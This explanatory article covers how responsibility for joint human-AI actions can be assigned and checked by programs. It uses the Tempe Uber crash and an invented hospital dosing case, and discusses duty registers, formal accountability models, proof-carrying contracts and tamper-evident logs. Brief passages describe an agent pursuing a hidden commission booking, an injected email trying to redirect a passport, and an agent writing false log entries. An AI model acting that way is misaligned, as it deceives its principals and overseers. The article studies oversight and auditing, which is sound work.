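# Machine-checkable responsibility for what humans and AI systems do together

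## Kinds of responsibility and what a computer can check

When a person and an AI system act together and someone is harmed, responsibility may fall on the operator, the organisation that deployed the system, the company that developed it, and whoever approved the action. Machine-checkable responsibility covers methods for stating, recording, dividing and auditing that responsibility in a form that a program can test. The methods come from computer science, safety engineering, law and philosophy. They include registers of duties, logs that reveal tampering, formal definitions of causation and fault, and simulations that rerun an accident with something changed.

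A participant is any human or software agent whose actions form part of an event. A party is a person or organisation that the law can hold to account. The driver of a car is both, while a program that steers the car is only a participant.

### Four kinds of responsibility

*Hart on Responsibility* reproduces a story about a drunken sea captain that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used to separate several meanings of "responsible". The captain had role responsibility for the safety of his passengers and crew, because that was his job. He got drunk every night and had causal responsibility for the loss of the ship, because he caused it. Hart also distinguished liability responsibility and capacity responsibility, the latter of which concerns soundness of mind.

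Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapted this scheme for safety engineers in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*. Causal responsibility means causing or contributing to an outcome, and a person, a program or a storm can have it. Role responsibility consists of the obligations that come with a position, from a specific task such as keeping patient records to a general duty of care. Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey a court order or undergo punishment. It includes liability, the legal obligation to bear the consequences of harm.

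Moral responsibility is harder to define. Ryan and colleagues treat it as answerability, meaning that other people may fairly ask someone to justify what they did, and whether that person is to blame depends on the reasons they give. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) set two conditions in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*. The person must have known certain facts about what they were doing (knowledge) and had some minimum of influence over it (control). Ignorance or powerlessness excuses them only if it was not their own fault.

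A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how all four kinds of responsibility can differ within one event. An Uber test car controlled by the company's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. It was designed not to use emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

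The software, Vasquez, Uber and Herzberg all contributed causally to the crash, Herzberg by crossing away from a crosswalk. Vasquez's role was to watch the road and take over in an emergency; Uber's was to assess the risks of its tests and supervise its operators. The NTSB found failures in both roles. Vasquez and Uber are morally answerable because they can explain and justify their conduct, whereas the software is not. Legal liability was much narrower. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability.

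The law can also hold a party responsible for harm it did nothing to cause. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of vicarious responsibility, which employers often bear for what their employees do.

Accountability differs from all four kinds. It is a relation in which someone must explain their conduct to another who can judge it and impose consequences. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, call the one who demands the explanation the principal. They point out that a driver who loses consciousness and crashes has caused the accident but does not have to account for it. The Tempe case shows other ways accountability can be absent. Uber had a role in assessing risk, but federal rules let companies decide whether to produce a safety assessment. Uber also settled the family's claim out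 of court and so avoided having to explain itself at a trial, which Ryan and colleagues call a missed opportunity.

Kacianka and colleagues had trouble identifying a principal in the Tempe case. They treat the car as the agent that gives an account, its video and logs as the explanation, and the halting of Uber's test fleet as the sanction. The principal might be Uber, the safety driver, a regulator or several of these. Since a car has no legal standing, it seems better to say that Uber owed the account and that the car's logs were evidence for it. It would still be unclear who was entitled to demand that account.

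### Gaps, many hands and crumple zones

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no party meets the conditions for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the term and begins with the ordinary practice for machines. Responsibility requires control, and a manufacturer passes control to the user by specifying how the product will behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

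Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using stored images of the ground it has crossed and records of how hard each stretch was to cross. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a growing number of such cases.

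According to Lang and colleagues, critics respond to this argument in one of two ways. Some deny that anyone did wrong. They argue that if a diagnostic system misses no more cancers than medicine already tolerates, a missed cancer is a misfortune and no one has to be blamed for it. Others trace the outcome back to a person. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, for instance, places responsibility on whoever chose to delegate the task.

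Lang and colleagues test these replies on a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to an AI system with a better record than his. The system is wrong and the patient dies. Tracing leads to the radiologist, but deferring was reasonable given what he knew. Lang and colleagues accept that the gap is real and propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily take on shares of moral responsibility, even when none of them deserves blame.

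Much depends on what a person must control to be responsible. Matthias gives good reason to think that nobody controlled the rover's particular mistake, but somebody decided to use a machine that would make mistakes of that kind. In a footnote about a learning elevator, he allows that its maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warning. Similarly, in the Tempe crash, people at Uber had chosen to rely on an operator for emergency braking, though nobody there chose the misclassification. Even when nobody is morally responsible, victims can still be compensated, because the law can impose liability without fault.

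The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in 1980. So many individuals and groups shape what a large organisation does that it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the result. Some people then escape blame unfairly and others receive it unfairly. A standard example is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how a software error misled technicians into delivering repeated doses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case to show how having many contributors, from programmers to executives, obscured the part that key individuals had played. In the Tempe case, too, Ryan and colleagues could attribute the poor risk assessment only to Uber as an institution, because the accident report named no individuals.

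Elish studies the opposite outcome, in which blame concentrates on the person nearest the machine. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. News reports concentrated on the pilots, but Elish describes how the aircraft's design made recovery harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. At extreme angles the computer rejected the sensor readings and stopped announcing a stall, so the warning returned whenever a pilot correctly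 lowered the nose. Under the certification rules, the autopilot counted as working properly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only component that could have malfunctioned.

Elish studied public perceptions of blame and left legal liability aside. French courts have since examined the roles of Airbus and Air France in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. In 2023 a Paris court found four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France but acquitted both of involuntary manslaughter, because it considered the causal link to the crash only probable. Both companies remained responsible in civil law, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023). In May 2026 an appeal court convicted them and called them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Air France, Airbus found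 guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Both said they would appeal to France's highest court, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Airbus (2026) objected that the judgment contradicted the investigating judges' decision to dismiss the case in 2019. Both courts could draw on the flight recorders, retrieved in 2011, but they disagreed about whether the companies' negligence had caused the crash.

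Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's pattern. She had a clear task and neglected it, so some of the blame was fair. But the NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works), and only Vasquez was convicted of a crime.

### What a program can check

A claim is machine-checkable if someone has stated it with enough evidence and precision for a program to confirm or reject it. Such checks apply most directly to role responsibility (whether the conduct matched the duty) and causal responsibility (whether the action made a difference). Moral and legal responsibility depend partly on the results, but also on excuses, fairness and standards of proof, which people have to judge.

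A program can check that nobody has changed or deleted entries in a tamper-evident log. In a common design, each entry carries a short fingerprint computed from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. The program recomputes all the fingerprints and compares the last one with a copy that an outsider holds. For the Tempe car, this could confirm that nobody had altered the entry that puts the start of steering at 0.02 seconds before impact. It could not show whether the car's clock was right, whether the log included everything relevant, or what Vasquez understood about her task.

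A program can check conduct against a rule only if the rule has no vague terms. It cannot check "Operators must pay attention", but it can check "While the car drives itself, the operator must not look away from the road for more than two seconds" if a camera has recorded the operator's gaze with timestamps. The program can list every violation, but people must decide whether two seconds is a sensible limit and whether the operator had a good excuse. A violation also does not show that looking away affected the outcome. And the check covers only rules that somebody wrote down. Because safety assessments were voluntary at the time of the Tempe crash, a company that had submitted none would have passed a check against the federal rules. The NTSB later recommended making the assessments compulsory.

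The usual way to check a causal claim is to replay a recorded incident with one action changed and see whether the outcome changes. Elish cites an expectation that the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber's software disabled, would have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg. A simulation starting from the recorded speeds and positions could test this.

Replaying an event requires a model of what depends on what. Kacianka and colleagues use structural causal models, which consist of background variables taken as given, variables that the model explains, and a function that determines each explained variable's value from the others. To replay an event, a program sets one variable to a chosen value and recomputes every variable that depends on it. They caution that the modelling is highly subjective and that any conclusion holds only relative to the model. For example, if Vasquez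 would have watched the road even less with the automatic brakes switched on, the replay will miss this unless the model includes it.

A replay can show that an action was a cause but not that it was a fault, and people often confuse the two. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments about two gardeners whose employer had told them which fertiliser to use. When asked what effect the fertiliser had on plants that died, participants mostly pointed to the gardener who had disobeyed. They did so more often when the disobedience was deliberate and less often when it was accidental. A replay tests only whether the outcome would have changed, so measuring how close each action came to being decisive requires a separate method.

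A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions by testing each step of the proof. Suppose engineers prove that a car will stop short of any pedestrian, provided that a warning sounds at least four seconds before impact and the operator brakes within one second of it. At Tempe the warning came late and the operator was looking elsewhere, so even a flawless proof would not have protected anyone. Logicians have also proved theorems about responsibility, including some showing that responsibility gaps exist in formal models of group decisions. The assumptions of these theorems include a definition of responsibility, and a proof checker cannot establish whether people should accept that definition.

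### The dosing example

An invented case is easier to calculate with than a real accident, which leaves disputed facts and incomplete records. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to propose drug doses. For one patient, the agent proposes ten times the correct dose. A separate checking program should stop such an order but does not. Two clinicians approve the dose, although the hospital requires only one approval. An infusion pump then delivers it, and the patient suffers harm.

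The AI agent and the checking program are participants but not parties, while the clinicians are both. The hospital and the developers of the two programs are also parties, although none of them took a separate step on the day. The pump delivers whatever dose is approved.

The patient receives the overdose and is harmed if the agent proposes it, the checking program raises no alert and at least one clinician approves it. Otherwise, the patient does not receive the overdose and is not harmed.

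## Duties and accepted risks written down in advance

In the dosing example, each of the five parties could claim after the overdose that catching the error was someone else's job. Organisations try to prevent such disputes by writing down in advance who must do what and which remaining risks somebody has agreed to accept.

### RACI tables and responsibility models

A RACI table has a row for each task and a column for each person or organisation involved. The letter R (responsible) marks whoever carries out the task, which can be several people. A (accountable) marks the one person who answers for the result. C (consulted) marks people who give their views before a decision, and I (informed) marks people who only hear about it afterwards. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) recommends tables of this kind for allocating responsibility when AI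 agents act. A program can check that every row has at least one R and exactly one A.

Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, also separates doing a task (causal responsibility) from answering for it (consequential responsibility). Software can hold only causal responsibility, because nobody can sensibly blame it. His "causal responsibility" is a job assigned beforehand, so it is closer to Hart's role responsibility than to having caused an outcome. Whoever answers for something has a goal to meet and must keep evidence of having met it. For building security, a goal might be that no unauthorised person enters, the evidence might be entry logs, and a related task might be a janitor's check of the doors every two hours.

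Sommerville lists six weaknesses in how organisations assign duties. A duty may have no holder, or several holders who each act on it without coordinating. The holder may not know about it, may lack the competence or resources, may have too many other duties, or may have no substitute when absent. He drew his models as diagrams for people to discuss. Simpson (2017), in *Formalised Responsibility Modelling for Automated Socio-Technical Systems Analysis*, worked on versions that a program can analyse, but warned that formal methods struggle with the scale and complexity of real organisations.

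### A duty register for the dosing example

Suppose the hospital had kept this register before the overdose:

| No. | Duty | Who performs it | Who answers for it | Acknowledged | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose a dose within the drug's limit | AI agent | Agent's developer | Yes | Proposal log |
| 2 | Raise an alert on any dose above the limit | Checking program | Checking program's developer | Yes | Alert log |
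| 3 | Compare the dose with the limit before approving it | Clinician A | Clinician A | Yes | Approval record |
| 4 | Compare the dose with the limit before approving it | Clinician B | Clinician B | No | Approval record |
| 5 | Test the checking program after every update | (empty) | Hospital | Yes | Test report |

To find unassigned duties, a program collects every duty that has no performer:

unassigned = {d : no participant performs d}

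It finds a performer in each of the first four rows and none in the fifth, so it returns duty 5. The hospital answers for testing the checking program, but nobody has the job of testing it. An update could disable the alert for one drug without anyone noticing.

The program can find duplicates by searching for identical duties with different performers, which here returns duties 3 and 4. The duplication may be deliberate, since Sommerville recommends giving critical duties to more than one person. It may also lead each clinician to skip the comparison, assuming the other will do it. The hospital would have to say whether Clinician B is a second check or a substitute. Sommerville expects most real duplicates to be partial overlaps. A search for identical wording would miss pairs like "check the dose" and "review the prescription".

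An uncommunicated duty is one that an organisation has assigned without telling the holder. Sommerville would look for these in meetings, but a program can search the acknowledgement column, which shows that Clinician B never confirmed duty 4. A "yes" in that column is not strong evidence that the holder knows about the duty, because people often acknowledge documents they have not read.

A search can't find a duty that nobody thought to list. According to Sommerville, designers most often miss duties when they consider only what normally happens. The hospital could add a column for who takes over when whoever normally performs the duty fails, and the program could reject any row that leaves it blank, so that someone at least has to think about the exceptions.

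### Three formal notions of accountability

A register of this kind takes for granted what it means to answer for something. Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote out three competing definitions in Z, a specification language based on sets and logic. Their model contains components, events, parties and accounts, where an account may be a log file or a witness's story. A party is *informed* about a component if it holds an account of something that the component did. A party is *responsible* for a component if it is informed about it and could take some action to correct it. The three notions of accountability build on these terms:

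- **Hall**, from psychological research on when people feel accountable: a component is accountable if at least one party is informed about it.
- **Lindberg**, from a survey of social science: a component is accountable to a party that is informed about it and either is responsible for it or helped to build it.
- **RACI**: a party is accountable for an event if it is responsible for a component that caused the event.

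Kacianka and Pretschner applied these definitions to the Tempe crash before the official investigation had finished, so they filled the gaps with assumptions. Under Hall's definition, both the chassis and the driving software were accountable because somebody held records about each. This definition requires some logging but sets no standard for its quality. Lindberg's definition also requires a list of corrective actions, which people usually draw up after an accident. Kacianka and Pretschner assumed that the driver could have braked and that the software could have reacted sooner. Under those assumptions, Lindberg's definition linked the chassis to the driver and the software to Uber.

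The RACI notion also requires a finding about causes. Kacianka and Pretschner supposed that Uber had fitted too few laser sensors to detect the pedestrian, took the software and the chassis to be the causes, and concluded that Uber was accountable. But applied literally, their formula also makes the driver accountable, because they had made her responsible for the chassis. They suggest that she is not accountable if only the laser sensor could observe the pedestrian, because she then had no chance to act. These assumptions fit poorly with the NTSB's later findings that the software did detect the pedestrian, Herzberg, and that the driver, Vasquez, was looking down. Whether Vasquez could have acted depends on whether the model includes what she would have seen if she had been watching the road.

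Kacianka and Pretschner doubt that any single definition is right. They argue for formal definitions because a regulator could publish its chosen definition in unambiguous terms, and a program could verify whether a system complies.

### Three designs for the Tempe car

Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, returned to the crash with a structural causal model and asked how the car's design affects who can be accountable. Each variable is true or false. *U* stands for Uber's influence, *V* for whether Volvo's emergency brake is enabled, and *D* for whether the driver tries to change course. *S* and *E* stand for attempts by the software and the emergency brake to change course. *T* is true if the car does change course, and *P* is true if it hits the pedestrian. In every design:

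E = V and not U

P = not T

The designs differ in what can change the car's course:

| Design | Equations | Could the driver have prevented the crash? | Who might be accountable in Lindberg's sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver can take over | S = U; T = S or E or D | Yes | Uber or the driver |
| The driver's input goes through the software | S = U or D; T = S or E | Yes, if the software obeys | Uber or the driver |
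| The driver has no control | S = U; T = S or E | No | Uber |

If *U*, *V* and *D* are all false, the car hits the pedestrian in all three designs. Changing *D* to true prevents the crash in the first two designs but not in the third, so the driver in the third design cannot have caused it. Kacianka concludes that the driver cannot be accountable for it either.

RACI accountability is impossible in all three designs, because the model has no variables for giving instructions or consulting anyone. RACI suits organisations better than cars. Kacianka and colleagues had noted that it requires much more logging than Lindberg's definition but can represent delegation and meetings. Hall's notion requires only that Uber, Volvo and the driver believe someone might evaluate their conduct. In the extreme case, a convincing bluff would be enough, even with no logging. Lindberg's definition also needs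 someone who can demand an explanation, and the model leaves this role to the authorities.

Accountability is clearest in the third design, but Kacianka observes that the other two may appeal to companies because a human in the loop makes the manufacturer's accountability less clear. This choice can create a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over the system takes the blame for its failures.

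The model wrongly uses a single variable, *U*, for both the software's attempt to avoid the pedestrian and Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's brake. At Tempe, Uber had switched off the brake and its software took no evasive action, but the equations do not allow this combination. They produce a crash only if *V* is false, and changing *V* to true prevents it. This makes Volvo look like a cause, although Kacianka wanted to rule Volvo out. Separate variables for Uber's two contributions would fix this, but a program that only recomputes the equations would not have detected the problem.

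### From hazards to accepted risks

Engineers use hazard analysis to discover duties that nobody has listed. They imagine how a task could go wrong, choose a safeguard, give someone the duty of maintaining it, and estimate the remaining risk, called the residual risk. Someone must then decide whether that risk is acceptable.

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York adapted the method to safety-critical AI. A team of experts first lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved, along with their tasks and the things they use, such as warnings or software libraries. The team draws a diagram of who is responsible for each task and who depends on it, then checks each task against a set of prompts, including "insufficient", "misassigned", "overloaded", "missing" and "late". In Ryan and colleagues' model of the Tempe crash, weak risk analysis at Uber contributed to a late collision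 warning, which increased the safety driver's burden. They acknowledge that they already knew how the accident had happened.

In the dosing example, the prompt "missing" for duty 2 covers the case where the checking program raises no alert. The overdose then reaches the clinicians without a warning. One safeguard is to test the program after every update, so the hospital enters a pharmacist's name in the empty cell in duty 5.

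Suppose the agent proposes a tenfold overdose in 1 of every 10,000 orders, the tested program misses 1 in 100 of these, and at least one clinician approves 1 in 10 of those it misses. If these rates hold at each stage, the residual risk is

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 10 million orders.

A hospital with a million orders a year would expect one such overdose per decade. But clinicians may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the dose is safe. If they approve half of the missed overdoses instead of a tenth, the hospital would expect one every two years.

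Mo and colleagues list four responses to a risk: avoid it, transfer it, reduce it or accept it. If the hospital accepts this risk, its medical director could sign an entry containing the estimate, the assumptions behind it and a review date. A program can check that every hazard has a safeguard with an owner, and that someone with the necessary authority has signed for the remaining risk. The estimate may still be wrong, and the patients who bear the risk have not signed the entry.

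Some residual risks are hard to quantify. Ryan and colleagues are developing an AI system that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop a related condition within six months. Some groups of patients are poorly represented in its training data, and careful data selection cannot easily correct this. The team also cannot test the system exhaustively, because there is no formal specification of what it should predict. The clinician, who may overrule the system, inherits part of this risk.

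Written risk assessments can also protect people from liability. Ryan and colleagues argue that it would be unreasonable to hold someone liable if they had diligently followed good safety practice and could show it. But engineers do not yet agree on what good practice is for machine learning.

### Proofs with named assumptions

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) goes further and blocks an agent's action unless the agent proves that the action complies with an agreement. The parties write the agreement in a formal language. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its access to the outside world. Before each action, the agent submits a proof that the agreement will still hold, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

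The main example is a travel agency's agent that arranges a three-night trip for a family. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7. The agency earns commission from one hotel, so the agent tries to book it. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. An AI model that both sides chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, so the agent books a different hotel, rated 8. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address, and the Airlock blocks that too. It does not need to detect the agency's motive or recognise the email as an attack.

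Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, provided some assumptions are true. For example, the payment company must not charge more than the Airlock authorised, and the hotel must keep the room it confirmed. The parties record each remaining assumption and who agrees to answer for it. This resembles the signed entry for a residual risk, except that the proof shows exactly which assumptions the guarantee depends on.

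In the dosing example, the contract could state that no dose may exceed the limit for the patient's weight. The agent could not prove this for a tenfold overdose, so the order would be blocked. But the proof would assume that the recorded weight and the table of limits are correct and that the pump delivers what the order specifies. The hospital might answer for the weight and the table, and the pump's manufacturer for the delivery. If a nurse had entered the weight in pounds as kilograms, the agent could correctly prove that a dangerous dose was within the limit. Investigators would then know which assumption had failed and who had agreed to answer for it, but a court would still have to decide whether that party was liable.

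A contract can also state the wrong thing. The family's agreement treats the AI model's hotel ratings as correct, so a bad hotel that the model rates 8 still satisfies it.

### Delegation credentials

An agent that acts for someone else may have to prove that it has permission. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement in which one party authorises a specific participant to do certain things, usually within limits and until a set time. The recipient may be able to pass on some of this authority by issuing another credential. A program that receives a request follows the chain of credentials back to a party it trusts. It checks every signature and expiry date, and confirms that nobody has withdrawn any of the credentials and that none grants more authority than the one before it.

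The hospital could sign one credential that lets the agent propose doses on a particular ward until midnight, and another that lets each clinician approve them. If the agent tried to approve its own proposal, the pump's software would reject the attempt. The tenfold overdose would pass this check unless the credential also set a maximum dose, because the agent had permission to propose and the clinicians had permission to approve.

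A valid credential shows that someone granted authority, but the person who granted it remains responsible. In Sommerville's account, someone who delegates a task still answers for the result and becomes the authority who judges how well the delegate has done it.

### What coding agents' terms and records say

In February 2026, the companies that sell AI coding tools mostly assigned responsibility through their terms of service. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) analysed 14 policy documents covering nine tools. The documents generally gave users the rights to the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI's terms said that users "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". Several companies required users to cover certain legal claims against the company. Anthropic's consumer terms capped its total liability at $100 or the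 amount the user had paid, whichever was greater. Treude argues that this arrangement makes sense when a person closely supervises the tool, but less so when an agent plans and carries out large changes by itself.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares such terms with the technical documentation for four coding agents and finds a direct mismatch at Cursor. Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions, but its documentation describes a product that does the evaluation itself and records the result as an approval. The tools also differ in what they require before an agent's code joins the main version of a program. Two require a person to act, one can approve changes itself below a risk threshold set by a person, and one only gives advice.

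Farrag and Saber found no record in the documentation that users had carried out the evaluation the terms require. In the hospital's register, the evidence column for this duty would be empty. An approval shows that someone or something with permission clicked a button, and even the usual tools for tracing software's origins establish only which identity ran a step. The finding covers only the documents they collected, and it needs some caution because other readers refuted five of the study's eight claims that something was missing.

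Government guidance is more general. According to Farrag and Saber, Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI makes human accountability one of its four pillars and adapts human oversight to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes. They note that such frameworks assign accountability to roles or firms. A company would still have to turn that into specific approvals and records before a program could check anything.

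### Owners without power

A register can name someone who has no power to carry out the duty. Sommerville calls this responsibility without authority and describes a related problem at a hospital he and his colleagues observed. The bed manager had to find beds for incoming patients, using a database that nurses were supposed to update whenever a bed became free. The nurses often updated it late because patients needed care. Sometimes they deliberately left a free bed marked as occupied to keep it for a patient whose planned surgery the hospital might otherwise cancel. The manager in charge of bed allocation could not order the nurses to stop, because they reported to the nursing director.

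The bed manager knew about this practice and, when the database showed no free beds, telephoned the wards or walked round them. A compliance program would have reported repeated breaches by the nurses. Yet hospital administrators recognised that letting clinical judgement override the database was often the best way to balance patients' needs against administrative ones.

A program can catch some of these mismatches if the register contains enough information. It can compare the chart of who answers for each duty with the chart of who manages whom, and report any owner who depends on people they cannot instruct. It can apply Kacianka and Pretschner's condition that a responsible party must have some corrective action available. It can also calculate whether the owner has enough time. If comparing a dose with its limit takes two minutes and a clinician receives 60 orders an hour, each hour's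 orders require two hours of checking, so the clinician cannot fulfill the duty.

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, Farrag and Saber point out that nothing in the Act classes coding agents as high-risk.

Formal authority is easier to record than the freedom to use it. Ryan and colleagues report that before the Tempe crash, Uber staff were under strong pressure to deliver and were discouraged from raising safety concerns. An entry giving one of them the duty of risk analysis, with full authority to halt testing, could have passed every check described here even if that person felt unable to halt it.

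## Records that show who did what

A duty register lists what people and programs were supposed to do. To find out what they did, investigators need records from the time of the event and some assurance that nobody has rewritten them. In the dosing example, the hospital keeps the log and might have to pay compensation because of what it contains, so the patient has reason to want that assurance.

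### How a log reveals tampering

A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, the log design described earlier, each fingerprint also depends on the previous one. A toy version uses ordinary arithmetic. Give each entry a number, multiply the previous fingerprint by 7 (starting from 0), add the entry's number and keep the last two digits:

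| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | After changing the dose to 5 mg | After deleting entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent proposes 50 mg | 50 | 50 | 5 | 50 |
| 2. Checking program raises no alert | 11 | 61 | 46 | 61 |
| 3. Clinician A approves | 21 | 48 | 43 | (deleted) |
| 4. Clinician B approves | 22 | 58 | 23 | 49 |

If someone at the hospital changes the dose in entry 1 to 5 mg without updating the stored fingerprints, an auditor's program recomputes the first fingerprint, gets 5 instead of 50 and reports a mismatch. If someone deletes Clinician A's approval, the program computes 49 for Clinician B's entry, but the stored fingerprint is 58.

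A more careful forger would also recompute all the later fingerprints, making the altered log consistent. But the log would then end in 23 or 49 instead of 58, and anyone outside the hospital who had kept the original final fingerprint would notice. An outside copy is also needed to detect missing entries at the end of the log. If the entry for Clinician B's approval is missing, the chain stops at 48 and every remaining fingerprint is correct.

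Digital signatures show whose key was used to approve an entry. Each signer keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature from the entry's fingerprint. Anyone can use the public key to check that this private key produced the signature and that the entry has not changed since. The hospital could not forge Clinician A's approval without Clinician A's key. However, a colleague could sign an approval at Clinician A's unlocked computer, and anyone who deletes an entry also deletes its signature.

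To check a hash chain, an auditor has to go through the whole log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes it possible to check one entry alone. With H as the hash function, the tree for four entries is:

a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)

p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d)

root = H(p, q)

To prove that Clinician A's approval is in the log, the hospital gives the patient's lawyer entry 3, *d* and *p*. The lawyer computes *c*, then *q*, then the root, and compares the result with the root that the hospital published earlier. The lawyer sees no other patient's entries. In a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints.

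The hospital must publish the root somewhere it cannot alter, such as a log run by an independent organisation that returns a dated, signed receipt. Until then, it can rewrite entries without detection. If it publishes a root every midnight, it has twelve hours to rewrite the record of an overdose that happens at noon.

### What an intact log leaves open

A log protected against tampering can still contain false entries. If the agent records 5 mg after ordering 50 mg, the fingerprints will match and the signature will be valid.

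Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* that an agent's records of its own actions are useful but not enough to convince outsiders. They propose that users, agents and outside services each keep records, linked by shared identifiers. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Comparing the records could show where the request went wrong. Similarly, the infusion pump's own record of delivering 50 mg would contradict a false entry of 5 mg.

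Comparison can also expose some omissions, such as a delivery with no matching order. But an event that nobody logged anywhere has no fingerprint to compare. For example, a phone call in which a pharmacist warned a clinician about the dose might leave no record.

An approval entry does not show that Clinician A understood the request. The hospital could also log what the screen displayed and for how long. A display time of one second would be good evidence that nobody compared the dose with its limit, but a display time of one minute would not be good evidence that somebody did.

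### Log formats for AI systems

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined health system that uses an AI model to draft visit summaries. Months later, its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it had and who approved its wider use. In many organisations, they would have to search vendor documents, configuration files and emails for this information.

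Ojewale and colleagues propose recording human decisions in the same hash-chained log as technical events. Each approval names the person who decided and gives their reasons, the systems covered and any conditions. So does each waiver of the usual controls. A program can then check, for example, that an approval came before every deployment. For duty 5, the hospital in the dosing example could similarly check that a test report follows every update to the checking program.

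They also wrote a small open-source version, which checks a log by recomputing its chain. They say this check can confirm that nobody has cut the log short, but it can do so only if the auditor has the latest fingerprint from another source.

Their format mainly covers the history of a model, from training to deployment and monitoring. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for an agent's individual actions. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that has not endorsed it. Each entry records the agent's identity and software version, the time, the type of action, the outcome and the fingerprint of the previous entry. An optional field covers human intervention, with the operator's role or pseudonym, the reason, and what the agent would otherwise have done. No later entry contains the last entry's fingerprint, so the last entry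 needs a signature or an outside copy.

In an August 2026 revision, Sharif added a field that records whether the program wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Under the first version, a program could log a refusal afterwards, with no evidence that any check took place beforehand. The revision requires programs to log refusals before the action would have run. A program could still fill in the field falsely, so Sharif also allows for timestamps from an outside authority.

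Several other drafts compete with this one. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for recording whole conversations. Under the IETF draft *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the log's operator signs the entries, so the agent cannot forge its own records. The operator could still forge them, which matters if the same company operates the log and owns the agent.

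### Provenance graphs

A log puts events in order, while a provenance graph shows which events and data fed into which others. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general model for provenance called PROV in 2013. It has three kinds of node: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible for activities).

In the dosing example, the proposed dose is an entity. An arrow labelled "was generated by" runs from it to the calculation, which is an activity. Arrows labelled "used" run from the calculation to the patient's weight and the drug table, and one labelled "was associated with" runs to the AI agent. A program can list every recorded input and participant by following the arrows back from the pump's delivery.

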